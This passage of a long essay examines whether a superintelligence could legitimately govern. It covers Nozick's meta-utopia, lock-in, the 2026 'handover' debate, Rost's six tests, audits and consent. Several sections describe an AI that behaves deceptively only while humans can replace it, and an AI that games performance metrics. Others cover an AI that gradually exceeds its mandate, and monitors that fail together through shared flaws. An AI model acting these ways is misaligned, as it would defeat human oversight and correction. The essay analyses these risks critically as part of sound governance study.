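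A pause could even make people worse at thinking. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that commerce rewards people who understand the world, while people in a society without growth can get richer only at one another's expense, and so would have more use for moral propaganda than for honest argument. This is a serious objection to a reflection that stops growth, but Ord's version would let people keep getting richer with safer technology.

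Finally, there may be no single answer. Stocker gives the example of classical and Christian ideals, which people have failed to reconcile in two thousand years. Still, reflection might expose a terrible mistake. MacAskill's example is Aristotle, who was brilliant and morally serious but defended slavery. People who reflected for a century might discover a mistake as bad as that and still disagree about whether to live in a city or a monastery.

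### Nozick's framework for utopia

If several incompatible ways of life are good, people could live them side by side. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick lists people as different as Elizabeth Taylor, Bertrand Russell, Picasso and Moses, and asks whether any one society could be best for all of them. As Essential Scholars' *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains, he concluded that people should be free to form, join and leave many different communities. He called this arrangement a "meta-utopia".

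Nozick's framework is a minimal state, which protects people against force, theft and fraud and enforces their contracts. Communities inside it can be much stricter, as long as their members joined voluntarily. A commune might share all its property, and a religious village might ban alcohol. Bader notes in *The framework for utopia* that Nozick had already argued that no larger state is legitimate, and wanted to show that the minimal state is also an inspiring ideal.

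He begins with a model in which anyone can imagine a world and move to it, and everyone in that world can do the same. A world is stable if none of its inhabitants can imagine another lasting world where they would rather live. Nobody could remain a tyrant in a stable world, because the subjects would leave for one without him. Communities would also compete for members. If a village produces 100 units of value without the clerk and 112 with her, the other villagers gain by admitting her as long as she receives less than 12. If several such villages bid for her, her share would rise towards 12.

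If machines in a society with superintelligence can do everything the clerk does, the village in the model may produce 100 units with or without her, and nobody will bid for her. Her threat to leave would then give her no influence over how the village treats her. She would need income or property that did not depend on her being useful, and a minimal state would not provide either.

Nozick also distinguished two ways of finding a good society. People can design one from a description, or filter by trying many and dropping those that fail. He thought filtering made more sense for people with limited knowledge. Filtering is his answer to the lack of precedent, since each community people try gives everyone else evidence.

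He thought most utopians could accept the framework, including missionaries who hope to persuade everyone to live their way. It excludes those he called imperialistic utopians, who would force everyone into a single pattern. So the framework is not neutral either, but a person who wants to force her ideal on others has a weak complaint when they refuse.

### A waiting room with four doors

Karnofsky describes a meta-utopia for digital people, whose minds run on computers. Everyone begins in a waiting room with doors to the four worlds he described earlier. Door 1 leads to today's world without its most obvious evils, Door 2 to permanent pleasure, Door 3 to the world of ambitious art and games, and Door 4 to a calmer version of that world. Anyone can design another world and add a door to it, and the new world can contain its own waiting room.

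Each person also chooses a rule for reconsidering. Suppose the clerk chooses Door 3 and decides to remember that she can return at any time by silently reciting a pass code. Her brother chooses Door 2 and decides to forget that he can leave. After ten years he will find himself in the waiting room again, free to go back or try another door. They both live long enough for at least two attempts of 60 or 70 years each.

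The two rules protect against different dangers. The clerk can leave in her first week if she hates Door 3, but a pass code might be useless behind Door 2, where someone in a blissful stupor would never think to recite it. Her brother's rule guarantees that he will reconsider, but if his world turns miserable in its second year, he has to endure it for eight more. He could reduce this risk by choosing to return after one month, and then after one year, before agreeing to ten.

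Even so, the waiting room does not settle whose judgement should count. When her brother returns, he will judge Door 2 as someone who has just spent ten years in bliss. The designers must also stop people who remember the waiting room from convincing those who chose to forget it. Karnofsky includes this rule to protect the choice to forget, but it would also silence a visitor who had discovered that something was wrong.

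Karnofsky finds this arrangement more satisfying than any of the four worlds alone. His survey respondents also gave their highest rating to a description that emphasised freedom. But he does not expect anyone to build a utopia from a design like this, and he thinks gradual improvement through many separate decisions is a much better method.

### What a right to leave can replace

A framework like this could give the clerk much of what Saskatchewan gave the Manitoban. The clerk could visit a community, talk to people who had left it, and move there for a year. The first people to try each community would not have this help, so the framework would work best if they were volunteers who could recover from a mistake.

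The clerk could also watch where other people moved. MacAskill has written that emigration is at least some evidence that the new society is better for those who move. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* describes a case where this evidence would mislead. Suppose one society raises many children and another, slightly happier one raises none and relies on immigrants. The childless society attracts more people but could not survive without the other. MacAskill has also suggested that international rules might have to stop any country from becoming too populous. If the most popular society were full, migration would no longer show where people wanted to live.

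A right to leave is also of little use to people who have nowhere to go. *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?* (Ramsahoye, 2026) points out that existing states own nearly all the land, so people who dislike every existing society have nowhere to start another. Digital people would need computers instead of land, and the owner of the computers could decide which worlds to run.

Children do not choose the community they grow up in. Nozick saw this problem and thought somebody must ensure that children learn about the alternatives. Some communities would object, because they depend on keeping their children away from outside influences. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, for religious reasons. A child who leaves school at 14 can still move to Chicago at 18, but she will find it harder to make a living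 there.

Superintelligence could make this problem much worse. Ramsahoye imagines states that design their members' minds so that the members never want to leave. Nobody would emigrate from such a state, so an observer who judged societies by migration would give it a perfect score.

Somebody must also stop communities from attacking one another and from imprisoning their members. In a world of superintelligent weapons, that authority would have to be very powerful. A commenter on *AI 161 Part 2 Every Debate on AI* can imagine good futures in which a single superintelligence enforces hard boundaries and leaves people free within them. The clerk could then move between communities but not escape the system that enforced the boundaries, so she would need a separate reason to accept its authority. A right to leave also would not protect her from a disaster that reaches every community at once.

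### Open and closed borders

Ramsahoye asks what would happen to many communities over a long time. He classifies the possibilities by how well communities preserve their own cultures and how easily people and ideas can cross their borders.

| | Borders mostly closed | Borders mostly open |
|---|---|---|
| Communities preserve their cultures | People cannot leave separate enclaves | Many cultures coexist, and people move between them |
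| Communities lose their cultures | Culture stagnates everywhere | One culture replaces the others |

One culture can become dominant without anyone using force. Suppose there are ten communities of 1,000 people each, with equal numbers of births and deaths. Each year, 2% of the people in nine of them move to the tenth, which has better music and warmer weather. After 50 years, the tenth community has about 67% of the total population. After a century it has about 88%, and each of the others has about 130 people left.

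Nozick could say that this is fine because everyone who moved wanted to. But the people who stayed did not choose the result. With only 130 neighbours, they may be unable to keep a school open or find a spouse who speaks their language. They still have the right to live in their own way, but other people's choices have made that impractical.

Closing a culture's borders and filtering what its people read are the obvious defences, but they lead to what Aaron Aggarwal, in his part of the article, calls the "symmetry problem". Measures that protect a culture from outsiders can also trap its members and suppress dissent, while measures that free its members expose it to a takeover. Aggarwal thinks the solution, if there is one, is to make defences selective, and that nobody yet knows whether this is possible.

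Communities could refuse newcomers while letting their own members leave. This would prevent a takeover by immigrants, but it would not have saved the nine communities in the example, which lost their members through emigration. And if every community refused newcomers, nobody could use the right to leave. A workable framework would probably have to guarantee each person entry to at least one decent community, and some community would have to accept the duty to admit her.

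Ramsahoye would let a global authority use nonviolent means against regimes that trap their people, and he thinks it might have to exclude or even eliminate cultures that try to take over the rest. That may be necessary, but it gives the authority dangerous discretion. Officials who can decide that a culture is expansionist can use the same power against a religion that is merely good at winning converts.

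### Avoiding lock-in

Both approaches depend on avoiding lock-in, a state in which nobody can change a society's institutions or values. Viatopia has no purpose if one group has already fixed the future, and Nozick's framework stops working once a community can permanently prevent its members from leaving.

Superintelligence could make lock-in last far longer than any past regime. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) quotes a claim that an institution built on advanced AI could pursue its agenda for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. The review objects that this assumes an unlikely degree of peace between the great powers. That is a fair criticism of lock-in by agreement, but one country or person might impose it without anyone else's consent. MacAskill warns that a single person could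 in principle control an entire automated army, and a ruler with such an army would not have to worry about soldiers disobeying.

In *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill suggests giving citizens superintelligent advisers to help them keep power widely distributed, and developing communication tools that governments would find hard to censor. He also wants limits on the use of AI in coups and more than one supplier of military AI. These measures do not depend on any view of the ideal society, so the clerk and her brother could both support them now.

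A reader of Forethought's newsletter proposed that society should remain a viatopia forever and never give a final answer about how to live. This would avoid committing everyone to a mistaken ideal. But refusing every irreversible step would also be a lasting choice, and it could deprive people of whatever good those steps would have brought.

People therefore need rules for deciding when to take such a step, and every rule carries some risk. For example, a world assembly of 100 delegates might ban building superintelligence. If lifting the ban takes 67 votes, 34 delegates can keep it in force forever, which is what Hanson feared. If the ban lapses every ten years unless 67 delegates renew it, 34 can end it, and somebody may then build a system that nobody can switch off.

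Lifting the ban too soon is harder to correct than keeping it too long, because the delegates may never get another vote. If they keep it too long, they can lift it at a later vote, although people may have died in the meantime of diseases that superintelligence would have cured. This difference is a reason to require more votes for lifting the ban than for keeping it, as long as the delegates go on holding real votes. By the same reasoning, it should be much harder for a community in Nozick's framework to close an exit than to open one.

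## Whether people could have reason to accept rule by a superintelligence

The authority that stops communities from attacking one another, or enforces a ban on dangerous technology, might be a superintelligence. In the autumn of 2026, AI developers and writers on AI argued in public over whether anyone should want to give a superintelligence that authority.

### Alexander's proposals

The blogger Scott Alexander defended the idea in "Against Against Handover", an October 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten. He rejects "successionism", the view that AI systems should take over even if they kill people or trample on their interests, and separates it from support for handover. A supporter of handover puts human interests first and thinks that well-aligned AI systems in control might serve those interests.

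Alexander regards the state as a provider of services such as public order, coordination and redistribution. He argues that cities would let robots collect rubbish if they did it more safely and cleanly than people, and he sees no reason to treat legislators differently. He suspects that people who resist the idea think of the state as the highest expression of a nation, and so want one of their own in charge.

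But a legislator's job differs from a refuse collector's in ways unrelated to national pride. The payroll clerk can check the collector's work by looking at the kerb, and her council can hire another firm. A legislature decides which services people get and who pays for them, and it can jail people who don't comply. She might happily accept automated services but still object to automating the decisions about what those services are for.

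Alexander sets out five proposals, from weakest to strongest, and calls the first "Kemalist AI". He argues that an official who wants to be a tyrant in today's democracies needs workers to run the economy and soldiers to obey orders, and these people believe in democracy. AI could replace them, and whoever commanded it could then seize power permanently. Requiring the president, the speaker of the House and the joint chiefs of staff to approve each order wouldn't rule this out, because they could seize power together. Alexander would therefore align military AI with democracy itself instead of with any person or group.

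The name seems to refer to Turkey, whose army long saw itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's secular republic. That precedent is not encouraging, since the army overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980, saying it was protecting the republic. An AI army would have to make similar judgements, such as whether a president who postponed an election for three months during an epidemic was being prudent or staging a coup.

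In the second proposal, "President Claude", a constitutional amendment lets an AI system run for office. Alexander imagines a ballot with four well-known politicians and a future version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. This version cannot lie, wants only to serve people, and asks for advice when it needs it. He expects readers to insist that it has a hidden flaw, and asks them to suppose that it does not.

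Anyone who would vote for this candidate has no objection in principle to an AI president. But the voter in Alexander's example knows the candidate is perfectly aligned only because Alexander stipulates it. A real voter would have to judge its alignment from its record, its makers' assurances and its opponents' attacks. The proposal is also more democratic than its name suggests, because the candidate has to win an election and voters could presumably remove it at the next one.

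The third proposal is a "Parliament of Angels", in which each citizen trains an AI representative, perhaps by writing essays or by naming a political commentator she mostly agrees with. The AI then votes as she would if she were better informed and could spend thousands of hours negotiating, and she can override it whenever she likes. Alexander wants to solve a problem in California, where interest groups hide payments to themselves in ballot measures with attractive titles, which an AI representative would read to the end. In his invented example, an "End Homelessness Act" spends one cent on homelessness and gives $10 billion to the group that proposed it.

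The clerk's right to override her representative is useful only when she can tell it has made a mistake. If it votes to close the bus depot where her brother works, she will notice. If it trades away something she cares about in a bargain with 40 million other representatives, she may never find out. Even if she does, she may not be able to judge whether she got enough in return. Alexander's last two proposals are stronger still, so similar doubts apply to them too.

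### What the opponents offer instead

Dean Ball, who leads a team at OpenAI that studies long-term futures, starts from the same danger as Alexander but draws the opposite conclusion about who should govern. In *These Parchment Barriers*, an August 2026 post, he argues that rulers have always needed many people to serve as soldiers and pay taxes, and that automation may end this need. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, which Ball adapted from a lecture at Harvard in October, includes a note that the views are the author's and not necessarily the company's.

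Ball imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and manufacture goods better than people can, even people with AI help. If human managers only slow the company down, its owners have a strong incentive to do without them. If this happens everywhere, markets may come to serve machines as much as people. He uses "silent consensus" to mean the expectation, common in the AI industry but seldom stated, that human primacy will end.

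Alexander describes people who choose AI government because it is better, whereas Ball describes people who end up under it because each firm is trying to keep up with its rivals. An argument that handing government to AI would be good cannot justify the process Ball describes, because nobody in that process is deciding whether it would be good.

Ball's positive case is weaker, according to *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a critical account of his lecture in The Harvard Salient, a student magazine. He defended what he called "human chauvinism", the view that humans should go on running the world because they built civilisation. People who build something have some claim to run it, but founders often hand a company to professional managers and are glad they did. Cohen's argument for keeping valuable things supports Ball's view better, because people may value self-government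 as their own practice and not only for its results. The magazine also objected to Ball's remedies, which included limiting knowledge of AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry. These would give a small group of humans control of the technology, the outcome Alexander most fears.

On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". According to Common Dreams, he thought the industry could instead give everyone more agency if it took a meaningfully different path. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, replied that Wang had neither described that path nor said that Meta would slow down or stop. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same month that a cure for cancer would be "a terrible sales pitch" if people had to give up all control of the future to get it.

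The blogger thezvi argues in *Being Against Handoverism* that AI companies know handover is unpopular but have nothing better to offer. For example, the computer scientist Boaz Barak wants people to stay in control by using AI to monitor AI and by keeping misaligned systems too weak to be dangerous. He also thinks the world is not on course to manage this. The blogger concludes that the only plan better than handover is not to build superintelligence.

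### The dispute about Anthropic

On 25 November the news site Axios reported that rival executives were pushing back against a view common inside Anthropic. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, Axios's sources described a consensus among some employees associated with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, that humans will and should hand over authority to AI safely instead of fighting to keep it. Anthropic disputed this and said that it trains Claude to preserve human control. Axios also mentioned an old company slide that came out in litigation. The journalist Garrison Lovely, who writes Obsolete, quotes it as reading "What is our vision for a better world", with the words "utopia ruled by god in a box" in brackets. The bracketed phrase is weak evidence of what the company plans to do, since it comes from an internal slide.

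Amodei denied within a day that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, and called the suggestion absurd. He wrote that defenders of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He thinks people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency even if that claim were true, and that this applies "word for word" to government by AI.

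The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* includes two of Amodei's earlier remarks alongside his denial. In late 2024 he predicted that AI systems would be leaders who give orders to humans and to other AI systems. In February 2026 he said that in safety-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Neither remark contradicts his denial outright, since the first is a prediction and the second may be about tasks. Amodei distinguishes between AI that does a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug, and AI that runs the world. This distinction is hard to apply in public administration, because deciding a benefit claim is a task for the agency and also an act of government toward the claimant.

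Part of the usual case against autocrats is that they are greedy, vain or badly informed, and Alexander's ideal president is none of these. The rest is that even a wise and honest ruler would need a right to rule. If that is sound, it applies to a superintelligence as much as to a king.

### Better judgement and the right to rule

The philosopher David Estlund named the mistake of inferring authority from knowledge the "expert/boss fallacy" (Rost, 2026, *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*). A doctor may know better than a clerk what the clerk should eat, but this does not entitle the doctor to put a lock on the clerk's fridge.

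Estlund accepts that some people know more about politics than others, but he argues that this doesn't entitle them to rule, because reasonable people can disagree about who they are. This is persuasive for human experts, who often have interests and prejudices of their own, but it may be less persuasive for a superintelligence. No reasonable person thinks she can beat the best chess program, and an AI system might one day be as plainly superior at forecasting the economy. The political scientist Robert Dahl argued that no group of people had ever shown the knowledge and virtue it would need to govern everyone else. Rost points out that a superintelligence might have the knowledge, and then the case against its rule would have to rest on something other than ignorance.

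Under Rawls's idea of public reason, officials who exercise power over basic matters, such as rights and the constitution, owe citizens reasons they can follow and could reasonably accept. A court may not strike down a law because God told the judges to. A superintelligent court that said its full argument was too hard for humans would fail this standard for a similar reason. Public reason applies less strictly to some government decisions, so a superintelligence could still set bus timetables without giving reasons that people can follow.

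Joseph Raz's account of authority is more promising for supporters of AI government. On his "service conception", someone has authority over you if you would act better on the reasons you already have by following their directions than by working things out for yourself. The clerk already has reason not to poison her family. If a food agency tells her to keep raw chicken below a certain temperature, she will avoid poisoning them more reliably by obeying than by studying bacteria. She doesn't have to understand the rule, and as long as the agency is reliable, its instruction replaces her guesswork.

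On this account, authority varies by person and by matter. The agency has authority over how the clerk stores chicken but not over how she votes, and it may have less authority over a microbiologist than over her. Raz also excluded matters in which deciding for yourself is more important than deciding well. A machine might choose a better husband for the clerk than she would, but few people think she should have to marry him. So the service conception could justify a superintelligence's authority over particular people in particular matters, but not a general right to govern.

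Lovely, who also complains that nobody voted for AI, sees some merit in letting machines decide matters where they are better at achieving what everyone prefers. But he thinks individuals handing over specific decisions is very different from a few technologists permanently handing over everyone's decisions. Raz's theory can support the individuals' choice, but it offers very little support for the technologists'.

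Philip Pettit's objection would apply even to a ruler that always served people well. He defines freedom as non-domination, meaning that nobody has uncontrolled power to interfere in your life. A slave whose master is kind and never gives an order is still not free, because he depends on the master staying kind. Pettit thinks a state can coerce its citizens without dominating them if they share control of it equally. By his standard, Alexander's virtuous machines would dominate people unless people could effectively overrule them.

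Alexander replies that we have already handed our government to soldiers, who could overthrow it if they stopped believing in it. He thinks handing it to AI soldiers would be much the same, only more final. But an army of 500,000 people cannot turn on the public unless a great many of them agree, and they have parents and neighbours among the people they would have to shoot. If the AI soldiers all ran copies of one model, they would probably all refuse or all obey. The finality would also matter a great deal to Pettit, because people who can never take power back are completely dependent on whoever has it.

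His theory does not clearly favour human rulers either. Once superintelligence exists, the few people who command it could dominate everyone else, and they might be less kind than the machine. The clerk would then have to choose between two masters, and on a theory of non-domination she might have most reason to oppose building the technology at all.

### Rost's six tests

Rost, who runs an organisation that studies how to govern advanced AI, combined these theories in a framework he published in April 2026. He applies it to a fairly modest arrangement in which a superintelligent system has one defined job, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. Human institutions keep all their other powers, can suspend or dissolve the system, and have to renew its mandate periodically. He also assumes that the system honestly tries to do its job. The arrangement has to pass all six tests.

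| Test | What it asks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess and accept the reasons for its decisions? | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest and control it? | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government cannot? | Structural failure that better design might repair |
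| Resilience | Can society cope if it breaks down? | Structural failure that better design might repair |
| Accountability | Does it have to explain itself and face consequences? | Failure that technical progress might remove |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Unsolved, and dependent on technical progress |

Rost calls a failure structural if it would occur however engineers built the system, because it comes from the gap in ability. He thinks all these theories of government depend on the assumption of "cognitive comparability", meaning that rulers and ruled have roughly the same kind of mind. Philosophers never had to state it because it had always been true.

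The clerk might object that she already can't follow much of what her government does, such as how officials forecast tax revenue. But other people could follow the forecasts after a few years of training, and some of them work for newspapers or opposition parties and would want to expose a mistake. Rost gives the example of a judge's 200-page opinion, which hardly anyone will read, though a sufficiently diligent reader could.

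His best illustration is the central bank. Politicians are tempted to cut interest rates before elections and leave the inflation for later, so many countries let independent experts set the rates. Three checks restrain the experts. They publish the minutes of their meetings, they have to answer legislators' questions, and politicians can decline to reappoint them. If the minutes are vague, a committee can press the governor for an explanation, and if the explanation is poor, the government can still replace her.

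Suppose, for illustration, that each of these checks misses a seriously bad policy 30% of the time. If they fail independently, all three miss it only 2.7% of the time (0.3³ = 0.027). Now suppose a superintelligent system replaces the governor and manages the whole economy. It publishes its reasoning, but the legislators' economists cannot evaluate it. It answers every question fluently, but the committee cannot tell whether the answers are good. Legislators may still have the power to replace the system, but they do not know whether they should. All three checks now depend on the overseers' ability to judge the system's work. If that ability fails 30% of the time, all three checks fail together 30% of the time, and bad policies get through about eleven times as often.

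With a real central bank, members of the public such as the clerk can also see what happens to prices without reading the minutes of its meetings. Rost accepts that outcomes might remain visible under a superintelligence, but thinks overseers would lack the tools to work out what caused them.

Rost also considers the objection that his tests decide the result in advance, because he took them from democratic theories that assume citizens can understand and contest decisions. He answers that the tests give varied results for existing institutions. Central banks largely satisfy accountability, while emergency powers strain corrigibility. This shows that the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but not that any superintelligent ruler could ever pass them. And since Rost admits that no real institution passes all six perfectly, someone could accept everything he says and still prefer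 an AI administration to a corrupt human one, knowing which safeguards she would be giving up.

### Hidden reasoning and reasoning beyond anyone

Reasoning can be inaccessible because somebody has hidden it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, as long as they received warnings about its limits. Defendants could not see how the program worked because the company that made it kept the method a trade secret. It was a fairly simple statistical model, and later research found that it predicted no better than untrained volunteers who had a few facts about each case. The company could have ended the secrecy by publishing the method.

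People might be able to inspect every step of a superintelligence's reasoning and still not understand it. Rost calls this incomprehensibility and expects it to be the normal case, because a system that governs better by thinking in ways humans cannot would lose its advantage if it had to reason as they do. Better tools for examining the inside of an AI system could reveal hidden reasoning, but they would not make incomprehensible reasoning understandable.

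Rost's expectation may be too pessimistic. Finding a good answer is often much harder than following it. A solved sudoku takes a minute to check, however long it took to solve. A superintelligence might find a tax reform by a process that nobody could follow and then explain the reform in ten clear pages. Judges sometimes reach a decision by intuition and work out the legal argument afterwards, and higher courts review only the argument. If most good policies can be explained this way, the system could satisfy public reason. Rost concedes that the legitimacy failure would no longer need new theory if hidden reasoning were the only problem.

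A clear explanation can also leave things out. Every sentence in the ten pages might be correct, and they might still never mention that the reform will close half the country's small farms. When a human government leaves out something like this, a farmers' union finds the omission and tells the newspapers. If a superintelligence wrote the ten pages, the clerk would need someone who could find what it left out.

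### A record built in small steps

No past society can show how a superintelligence would govern, so its supporters could try to produce the evidence themselves. They might let it run something small, such as parking fines in one city, while keeping the power to take the job back, and give it more to do if it performed well. This approach fits Raz's theory of authority, because people can learn that an authority is reliable without understanding its reasoning.

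Such a record is good at exposing incompetence. Suppose a system that decides benefit appeals has a 65% chance of being sound, a 30% chance of being careless, meaning that it gets one case in a hundred badly wrong, and a 5% chance of being deceptive, meaning that it will decide well only while people can still replace it. Auditors check 500 decisions and find nothing wrong. A careless system would pass this audit less than 1% of the time (0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0066), so the probability that the system is careless falls from 30% to about 0.3%. But a deceptive system is as likely to pass as a sound one. The probability that the system is deceptive therefore rises from 5% to about 7%, because the audit has nearly ruled out carelessness.

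More audits of the same sort would not help, since a deceptive system would pass them all. People would need a different kind of evidence, such as findings from inspecting the system's goals directly.

Rost raises two further problems, which get worse as the system is given more to do. The first is that a good record means things went better than they would have otherwise, which is very hard to judge when the system changes everything around it. The second is that the system can anticipate how people will measure its performance. If a government judges it by hospital waiting times, the system might shorten them by getting family doctors to refer fewer patients. Auditors could catch this in one hospital, but Rost thinks that eventually only a superintelligence might be able to tell whether a measure still reflected what people cared about.

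The people who keep the record may also get worse at keeping it. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital where AI helps to read scans. Junior radiologists study the AI's annotations and learn to spot what it marks. Senior ones lose practice and catch fewer of the errors it misses. The doctors then confirm its suggestions, and it learns from their confirmations. Its measured accuracy could improve for years while fewer and fewer people could notice its mistakes.

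Keeping each job revocable is difficult. Legislators who see the system handle parking fines well may sensibly put it in charge of traffic, then policing, then the courts. In a crisis it may exceed its mandate, and people may approve afterwards because it helped. And since most problems are connected, it can always argue that it needs a little more authority to do its present job. Rost expects all three pressures at once. As with other small reforms, voters could approve every step and still be unable to reverse the result.

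Rost's example of someone who gave power back is Cincinnatus, whom the Romans made dictator in 458 BC. He dealt with a military emergency in sixteen days and resigned, although he could have stayed in office for six months. But he lived among people who expected him to step down and could have punished him if he hadn't. Over the following centuries that pressure weakened, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life.

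A government could slow these processes down. It could keep some regions under human officials for comparison, in the spirit of Popper's piecemeal method, and take the job back for a month every year to make sure it still can. These precautions would sacrifice some of the benefits, but they would give the clerk fairly good evidence about parking fines or benefit appeals. That evidence would be much weaker for judging a system that runs a whole society, for the reason Gaus gave. It would be gathered while human institutions still surround the machine, and general rule would remove those institutions.

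### Machines that check machines

Other superintelligences might be able to evaluate a superintelligence that humans cannot. Rost analyses a single system because it is the simplest case, and he suggests that several systems with different goals might check one another. Society would then have a better chance of surviving the failure of any one of them. Barak's plan to use AI for monitoring relies on a similar idea.

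People can learn something from disagreements between superintelligent systems without understanding either side's argument. If two systems predict conflicting effects from a tax reform, people know that at least one is wrong. One system might point to a single false figure in the other's argument, which an accountant could check.

The benefit of having several monitors depends on their making different mistakes. Suppose each of three monitors misses 10% of bad decisions. If their mistakes are unrelated, only one bad decision in a thousand will get past all three. But if half of each monitor's misses come from a flaw that all three share, about one in twenty will. Shared flaws seem likely if companies train their systems on much the same text, using similar methods, and perhaps use one system to help build the next.

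Systems can also produce bad results together even when each one behaves well and does what its owner wants. Trivedi and colleagues note that pricing programs have learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating or being told to. They also imagine rival booking agents in San Francisco that make phantom reservations to secure tables for their users, while restaurants respond by overbooking. The restaurants are then officially full, but tables sit empty and diners go hungry.

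Having several rulers would also give people no more control over those who rule them. If three superintelligent systems restrained one another perfectly, no single one could dominate the clerk, but the three together still could. A medieval peasant whose king and bishop kept each other in check might have had an easier life because of it, but he had no say in what they decided. Pettit's test requires that ordinary people can contest the outcome, so the system of checks has to include people who can understand enough to object.

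### Results that nobody has to understand

Mathematicians already accept some results whose proofs are too long for anyone to read. In 2016 three computer scientists proved that every way of colouring the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 red and blue gives all three numbers in some Pythagorean triple, such as 3, 4 and 5, the same colour. Their proof took up about 200 terabytes. A program much simpler than the one that produced the proof can check each step, so people can trust the result if they trust the checker and understand the statement it checked.

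A superintelligent administration could offer guarantees of this kind. It might propose a tax code of a million clauses, with a proof that no clause contradicts another, that two people in identical circumstances always pay the same, and that nobody who earns less than $20,000 pays anything. The clerk could understand these three statements without reading any of the clauses. Independent engineers could write the program that checks the proof, and a rival system could look for bugs in that program. A proof is better than a track record in one respect, because it is equally good whether an honest or a deceptive system produced it.

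But such a proof is about the text of the tax code, not the economy. To prove that the code will raise enough money, the system has to assume something about how people will respond to it. If that assumption is false, the conclusion can be false even when the proof contains no errors. Nobody has yet been able to observe whether such assumptions hold in a society with superintelligence.

People also have to choose which guarantees to have proved. A code can satisfy all three guarantees and still bankrupt everyone who earns $21,000. The clerk could add a fourth guarantee to prevent this, but she would have to think of the problem first. A superintelligence could help by listing conditions that people tend to forget, if she could trust it not to leave any out.

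### Judgements of value

Suppose a system has passed every audit, rival systems produce the same figures, and a checker has confirmed its arithmetic. It offers a government two plans for policing benefit fraud. Plan A wrongly stops payments to 20 people a year and misses $20 million of fraud. Plan B wrongly stops payments to 100 people and misses $5 million. Compared with Plan A, Plan B cuts off one more innocent person for every $187,500 of additional fraud it prevents. No track record or proof can establish whether that is worth it. The clerk may think Plan B is cruel, and her brother may think Plan A is unfair to taxpayers.

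The obvious solution is to let people choose the goals and the machine choose the means. Britain divides monetary policy in a similar way, with the government setting an inflation target and the Bank of England setting interest rates to meet it. Amodei seems to want something similar on a larger scale, since he has written about AI that helps citizens find common ground while humans still make the political decisions.

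This works for a central bank because it has a narrow job and a goal that can be stated as one number. Even so, raising interest rates hurts people with mortgages and helps people with savings, and the bank has to accept some such effects to do its job. A system that ran most of a government would constantly make choices that help some people and hurt others, and no parliament could vote on each of them. Legislators would have to give it general instructions, such as how much weight to place on innocent claimants, and then ask it what those instructions would lead to. People often change their minds about a principle when they see its consequences, so if the system decided which consequences to show legislators, it could influence their goals without disobeying an instruction.

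Some people would go further and let a superintelligence judge values too, because they think it would be wiser than we are. If it told the clerk that Plan A was better and gave an argument she could follow and accept, she would have her own good reason to choose Plan A and would not need to treat the machine as an authority. If she could not follow the argument, she would have to take its word.

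A person might have some basis for trusting a superintelligence's moral judgement if it had often predicted what she would come to believe after thinking hard about a moral question. But even fifty correct predictions would show only that it could predict her opinions, and if it talked to her every day, it might be right because it had shaped them. Auditors can't check its moral judgements the way they check benefit appeals, because people who disagree about values also disagree about which answers are correct.

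## Whether people must actually consent, and what they say when asked

Even if nobody can check a superintelligence's moral judgement, its builders can ask people whether they want it. In a *60 Minutes* interview that aired in November 2025, Anderson Cooper asked Amodei who had elected him and Altman. Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one," and said he was uneasy about a few companies and a few people making such decisions (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*). The clip circulated again in late November 2026, when the conservative site Townhall (2026) used it to ask whether technology should be put to a vote at all.

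Cooper had also said that nobody got together and asked for such a massive change to society. That objection matters more than whether anyone elected Amodei, because voters could elect the head of an AI company without agreeing to live alongside superintelligence.

### The argument for consent

The argument that builders need people's actual agreement runs roughly as follows:

1. Superintelligence would change nearly everyone's life, and might take over some of the power to govern them.
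2. People might be unable to reverse the change.
3. Nobody could opt out of it.
4. Nobody may impose a vast, irreversible and inescapable change on other people without their agreement.
5. People have not agreed to this one.
6. So nobody may build a superintelligence until they do.

The first three premises are forecasts, so the argument weakens if change turns out to be slow or easy to undo. The fourth is the moral premise, and it needs all three conditions. A new tax doesn't meet them all because the next government can repeal it, even though people can't escape it in the meantime. Neither does burning one's own savings, which is irreversible but mostly affects the person who does it.

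History seems to contain counterexamples to the fourth premise. Nobody asked English hand-loom weavers to agree to the power loom, and few people now think that inventors should have waited for their permission. But no inventor of the time planned industrial society or could have prevented it, whereas AI companies announce in advance that they intend to build systems that can do nearly all human work, so they could ask people for their consent first.

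Good odds would not remove the need to ask people for their consent. In a Daily Maverick column, Steven Boykey Sidley quotes the technology critic Tristan Harris, who claims that the heads of the leading AI labs privately expect an 80% chance of utopia and a 20% chance that everyone dies. Harris complains that six people are taking this bet for eight billion. His account of their private views is second-hand, but his complaint doesn't depend on the odds. A surgeon who operates on a competent patient against her will wrongs her even if the operation has a 99% chance of success.

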